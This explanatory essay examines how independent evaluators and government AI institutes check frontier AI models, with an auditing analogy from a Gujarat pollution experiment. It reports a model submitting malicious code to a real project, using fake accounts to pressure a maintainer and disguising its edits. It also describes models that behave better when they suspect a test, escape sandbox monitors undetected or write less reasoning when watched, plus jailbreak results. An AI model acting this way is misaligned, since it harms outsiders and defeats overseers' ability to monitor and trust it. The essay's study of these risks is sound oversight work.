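In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators, which links to posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The letter welcomes the idea and sets out the minimum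 conditions for it to be credible.

Under the Forum's conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control. An AI company could not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or tie any reward to their findings. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings and the terms they work under, and should be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. The company should be allowed to redact evidence only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. It should not be allowed to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding should be secure even if they reach such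 conclusions.

The last condition is that evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including access to systems, data, rooms and candid one-to-one talks with staff. The signatories do not regard these arrangements as a substitute for wider transparency. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

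### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. This level of access comes close to what the Forum asked for.

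Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists two other organisations working as evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

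On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove information that could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible worry because the evidence concerned how to do AI research quickly.

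METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The findings that depend on redacted evidence are conclusions from undisclosed evidence in Shlegeris's sense, but METR labels them as such. METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The redactions prevent other experts, who might have read the evidence differently, from examining it.

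The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though a figure above two also seemed plausible to it. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

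The public sentence was accurate, as "0 of 16" had been in the staff survey, but this time a second public document would not have exposed the problem, because the figure of 1.97 came from private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator working in Anthropic's offices and subject to its redactions had therefore publicly disagreed with the company on a matter of some importance.

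### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its own embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

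METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can choose its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitors.

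Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will help monitor and debug training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares the arrangements whose terms are best known.

| | METR's gpt-oss review, 2025 | METR's four-company pilot, 2026 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 |
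|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Draft paper, data description, transcripts | Best internal models; private information on use and monitoring | Internal tools and systems, close to the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Several weeks | One month | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
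| Payment | None | None | None | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | OpenAI could ask for cuts before approving | Companies could redact their own private information | Anthropic may redact any private information | OpenAI may ask, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask, for any private information |
| Publication | Only with OpenAI's approval | No approval needed | No veto over the risk analysis | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
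| Exit or dispute | OpenAI could refuse approval | Companies could leave silently | Anthropic can withdraw access | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce can report refusals and appeal to a board committee |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of the Forum's condition on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. The terms are better in other respects. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take complaints directly to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive an unredacted copy of the report.

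Evaluators' right to describe the conditions they worked under is one of the larger gains since 2025, when OpenAI's standard contract treated the terms as secret. A reader who knows that an evaluator asked for certain records and did not get them can judge the rest of the report accordingly.

### Could OpenAI withhold a finding?

Under the 2025 contract excerpts, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, so OpenAI could withhold a great deal. The 2026 agreements let it withhold less, and how much depends on the assessor and the kind of finding.

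*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to assess its conclusions. These terms could still leave readers with little besides Apollo's word for a conclusion.

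Transluce faces a firmer limit on what it may publish. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. This rule would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

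Under a special rule for conversations with OpenAI staff, Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish if it found one. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

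A decent argument for this rule is that engineers misremember, and that a formal statement commits the company in a way casual conversation does not. But the rule also sends the evidence back through the audited party, as happened when Wirecard's trustee replied to Wirecard instead of to its auditor, EY.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before they become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as one of the seven principles OpenAI published in September. Security researchers routinely give companies such a delay so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company repairs it. If the delay had a fixed end, evaluators could still publish the finding afterward.

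### The critics of OpenAI's terms

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing good partners when nobody was forcing it to act. He also thinks the programme plainly fails to meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. This looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

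He is least persuaded by Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But Goodfire writes mainly for its client's own researchers, which is a different job from being a witness.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on talking to staff. She told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive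 conversation.

That last rule matters because the employees most worth hearing are often ones management would not think to put forward, and someone with a complaint is unlikely to make it if the company has to know about the conversation. Von Arx's own reason was that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims. Both sides could be right. METR may learn more from narrow access to the right training run than from general access to the building, as long as it already knows which run to look at. But Slack and unplanned conversations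 are how an evaluator learns that it has been looking in the wrong place.

### Depending on the next invitation

Even under generous terms, an evaluator stays only as long as the company allows. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, so Amodei's comparison with banking fails on the most important point.

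Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough, citing METR's own disclosures. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the client would normally have to step aside.

The criticism of METR's power is hard to answer. Money is less of a problem, since METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. But an accounting firm that loses one client can still do the same work for others, while METR can't make up for lost access elsewhere because only a few companies build the most powerful models.

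It is less clear how much this dependence distorts the results. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that it doesn't simply say what its hosts would like. In May 2026 it published both its original review of another Anthropic risk report and an update that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix setting out the differences (METR, 2026). But outsiders see only the disagreements that METR thought were worth publishing. The pilot report confirms that there were others, at least minor ones.

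Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, raises a different worry about relying on trusted insiders. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make structured claims that anyone could clearly prove false. They publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

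If she is right, evaluators are making judgements in a field that has not yet worked out how to make them. Other researchers then need to see the evidence so they can argue about it and develop better methods. A trusted witness can settle whether a particular log exists, but the witness's opinion is worth less on a question like how much risk the log implies, and keeping the evidence hidden is then a greater loss.

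### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An evaluator may get access, find a problem and publish it, and the company may still change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to measure how often companies respond. It reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might matter for safety under the companies' own published frameworks. The study classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks.

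For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

That last requirement makes the 86% an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw without crediting whoever found it would count as not having responded. If companies had fixed half of the 154 this way, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, and outsiders could not tell. The paper therefore concludes that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently.

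OpenAI documented its response to the gpt-oss review, listing which recommendations it had adopted and giving reasons for rejecting the others. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, but in October it reported that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. This case is harder to classify, because a study like the Belfer Center's would count the change only if OpenAI credited the testers, though that credit matters much less for safety than whether the monitoring works.

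An embedded evaluator can check that by going back to see whether a promised fix exists. But none of the terms in the table obliges a company to act on a finding, or to explain why it has not. The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal rules for how companies must respond to findings and how fixes are checked. Governments have not supplied such rules so far. The paper found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one of those cases led to binding action.

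## Government AI institutes as witnesses

Governments have made few rules about what evaluators find, but some employ their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both began as "AI safety institutes" around the end of 2023 and took their present names in 2025. They test new models, often before public release, mainly for abilities that worry security officials, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

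Government AI institutes have mostly gained access to models by invitation. Leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. These arrangements did not let either the British or the US institute block a release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. About a month earlier the institute had published an embarrassing report on Mythos 5, though the timing doesn't show that the report led to the decision. The institute was testing Mythos 5.1 by October and got Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic decided each time whether to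 give it access.

### What a state adds

A government can give its staff security clearances, so they can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. Because it pays them, they don't need a fee from the developer. It could also pass a law requiring developers to provide access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

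Even without such a law, the British institute has access that most outsiders don't. Developers switch off their filters against hacking for its tests, and it has recently read models' full chains of thought, while customers often get only a summary. In early 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to American organisations and the British institute. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the restriction worried central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries.

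The UK AISI publishes a fair amount. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. One of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so government evaluations also face the usual doubt about whether the tested version matches the released one.

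A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the limits of this access. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer points out, so it could not report whether the released safeguards worked, which was the question that mattered most to the public. OpenAI also had no duty to wait for the institute before releasing the model.

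### What a state puts at risk

Ministers choose who runs these institutes. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then dropped him during onboarding and chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. This means that an American reader has to trust the Commerce Department as well as the testers, and a reader in another country may not want to. The change of director doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding.

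Secrecy is a harder problem for a state than for a nonprofit, because the state has good reasons for it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help people who want to break into networks. But the institute also withheld the developer's name when it published results in December 2026 for the newest model it had tested, which it calls DERWENT. Customers and legislators can do very little with a worrying score for an unnamed model, and outsiders can't check it.

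Several governments' names on one report may also add less independent evidence than they seem to. An international network of ten institutes has published three joint tests, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the institutes leading each test were the ones that ran the models. For a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Its staff are among the report's authors, but the paper found no record of Kenya running a model. Kenya's institute can vouch for its tasks, but it mostly repeats the leading institutes' account of what the models did.

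### Testing DeepSeek without an invitation

CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing the company to grant access. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could download them and run the models on its own computers. DeepSeek could not choose which versions CAISI tested, ask for redactions or cut off access.

CAISI published the results in September 2025, comparing the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives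 as the American models did.

Politics had shaped the evaluation. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House had told CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The comparison is also open to question, because a downloaded model comes without the filters a company may run around its own service, and three of the four American models were available only through their makers' services. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the filters rather than the models, though the fourth American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also had public weights.

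Still, a sceptic in Beijing can download the same model weights and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. CAISI also used private benchmarks, and readers have to trust its results on those. Its position was close to the reverse of the British institute's with GPT-5.5, because CAISI had an obvious political interest in the answer but outsiders could check much of its evidence themselves. The method works only for models whose weights are public, and it doesn't show how DeepSeek trains its models or what the company runs internally.

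### An attack during a test

In July 2026 others had to check the British institute itself. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

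In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The agent's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The institute had a better view of the agent than anyone else could have had, but nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself. The institute noticed the actions only on 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

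### Who examined the examiner

The institute published its own, fairly self-critical account on 4 August. It admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It now plans real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. It also began searching its old records for cases it had missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

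Even so, this was an audited party describing its own conduct from its own logs. GitHub held separate evidence because the fake accounts and malicious code had been on its site, and it confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules. The institute and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind, which was sensible for malicious code but also removed traces that an outsider could have examined.

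*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published separately on 23 October, finds that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This agrees with the institute's total of ten runs, because GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in the tenth. The agreement is weak evidence because Anthropic was reading the institute's transcripts and the two teams discussed their findings as they worked. A few researchers on each side could read the transcripts in full, and a larger group saw redacted versions.

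Anthropic's judgement of its model carries more weight than its count, because people seldom invent findings that embarrass them. A company in its position would prefer to blame the test, and its August statement was about the need to discuss how to evaluate agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October, it was describing severe overreach and dishonesty by Mythos 5 (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

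The institute published its second report on the same day, and this time it could run the model again under changed conditions, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer.

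After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, which would have reassured an evaluator who had only interviewed it. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That report covers the model's failings and leaves the institute's own to other work. A third party could examine both. In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still settling the scope. In October it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December 2026. Anthropic also has an agreement with METR, but it covers four other incidents, in tests built by a different partner.

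METR will again depend mostly on records that the institute holds. It also has existing ties to the parties, since six of its employees work inside Anthropic. Very few organisations could do this review, and most of them probably work with one side or the other. METR's review would be most useful if its scope included the institute's decisions, because the only detailed account of those so far is the institute's own.

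### When the model knows it is a test

Even a government institute with the right model, complete records, cleared staff and no political pressure could accurately report behaviour that the model produced only because it suspected a test. Boyle's witnesses did not face this problem, because the mercury fell to the same level whoever was in the room. Mary Toft did adapt to her witnesses, but the doctors exposed her by watching her constantly. That method would fail with a model that behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is watching, because closer watching would only produce more good behaviour.

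The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody is there to be hurt, in which case the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model holds back, which it may do if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it stays within the limits people have set.

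They looked for both in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which gave the model a chance to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 8% and 7%. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were much lower, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the replies from its tools were fabricated. Anthropic's later models did better than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behavior rather than from spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious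 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. Better training may be the right explanation, even though it is the one Anthropic would obviously prefer.

An invented model shows how misleading the trend could be. It misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If *s* is the share of test runs in which it is suspicious, the misbehaviour that an evaluator sees is

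$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - s) \times 10\%$$

An evaluator sees misbehaviour in 9.8% of all runs when the model is suspicious in 2% of them, but in only 0.4% when a second version is suspicious in 96%. The second version looks about 25 times safer, though both would behave the same way towards someone who had not aroused their suspicion.

An evaluator could look only at the unsuspicious runs. In 100 runs of the second version there would be about four, with a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four are clean. In 1,000 runs there would be about 40, which is enough to notice a problem. But those 40 may be unusual in some other way, such as having a short task, and a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

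### What the 96% means

The 96% figure comes from tests that the British institute, AISI, ran on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one test.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than knowing that it was. In its October study of simulated services, the institute counted a run as "considering" if the model merely raised the idea. If it used a similar rule here, a single passing remark would be enough. The figure also comes from one test, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model has such thoughts in ordinary use. It and Mythos 5's 2% can't be treated as a measured trend unless the tests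 and counting rules are known to match. Most importantly, the figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in the 96% than in the other 4%.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to answering that last question. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is arguably more worrying than the 96%, because it concerns choices rather than passing thoughts.

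It still leaves out the size and direction of the effect. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either, which seems a fair complaint. The tests would still be quite useful if awareness changed a model's choice of words, but they would be of very little use if it affected whether the model attacked someone, and the same 43% could result in both cases.

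For now, bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer on GitHub was simulated, often for unsound reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such files.

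The institute knows about these mistakes because it could read what the model wrote while working, but such writing is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the December post, found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

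The institute also tested how often models could escape a weakly protected sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without being detected by a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all its runs. Earlier models had escaped undetected in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

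Reading the model's reasoning as well should help, unless the model writes it with a reader in mind. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

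## Accreditation and pay: what makes a licensed auditor tell the truth

OpenAI's agents wrote down less of their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring them, but monitoring can make human auditors' reports more truthful. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on firms that measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state had certified all of these firms, but whether they reported honestly depended largely on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements.

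### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an audit firm, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

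Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator did not follow them up, but the court refused.

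The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", typically about ten days after the audit, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, the fund also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

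Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants that were under the old rules. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with a second team's findings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
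| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |
| Violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row follows from the others if auditors never reported a violation that did not exist. Under the old rules, 44% of readings broke the limit but auditors reported violations in 15 or 16% of readings, so they reported roughly one violation in three.

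The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. A reading slightly below the limit is convenient to invent because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

The new scheme may have attracted only the more honest firms, so the researchers looked at firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which also used the back-checks, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive. Still, the auditors' skill or character can't easily explain these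 results, because the same certified firms reported differently under the two sets of rules in the same season.

Pollution also fell under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under those rules than at the others. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear the consequences. This is discouraging for AI evaluation, because the Belfer Center found that policymakers seldom take up adverse findings about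 AI.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show the effect of each one alone. One clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the fund began paying for accuracy. They also argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe an auditor whom the fund had already paid. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Assigning auditors at random would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

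Even the full package left gaps. Each year, about three plants in ten filed no report. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters just for the day, much as a model may behave well when it detects signs of a test. The authors warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

### When hiding a fault pays

The incentives fit into a short formula. Suppose an auditor has found a fault and cares only about its own interests. It gains by hiding the fault when

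$$p \times R < A$$

where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the auditor, *R* is what the auditor then loses, and *A* is the future work or access it would lose by reporting the fault. The numbers below are invented, and *R* and *A* are in the same units, such as years of fees from one client.

| Situation | *p* | *R* | *A* | *p* × *R* | Hiding pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the auditor | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
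| The same, with penalties half as large again | 0.1 | 15 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| The same as the first row, with back-checks | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | No |
| An outside body assigns and pays the auditor | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | No |

Accreditation works mainly through *R*, because an accredited auditor has a licence to lose. But the auditor weighs that loss by *p*, the chance of exposure. If *p* is 0.1, the loss must exceed 20 for honesty to be the better choice, and if *p* is 0.01, it must exceed 200. The most a penalty can take is the whole business, which is what Arthur Andersen lost. Gujarat could already take away an auditor's certificate under its old rules, but hardly anyone checked the audits.

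Back-checks raise *p* quickly for an auditor who cheats often. If a second team repeats 20% of visits at random, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them back-checked. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch could be bad luck. The Gujarat scheme therefore scored auditors on their average error.

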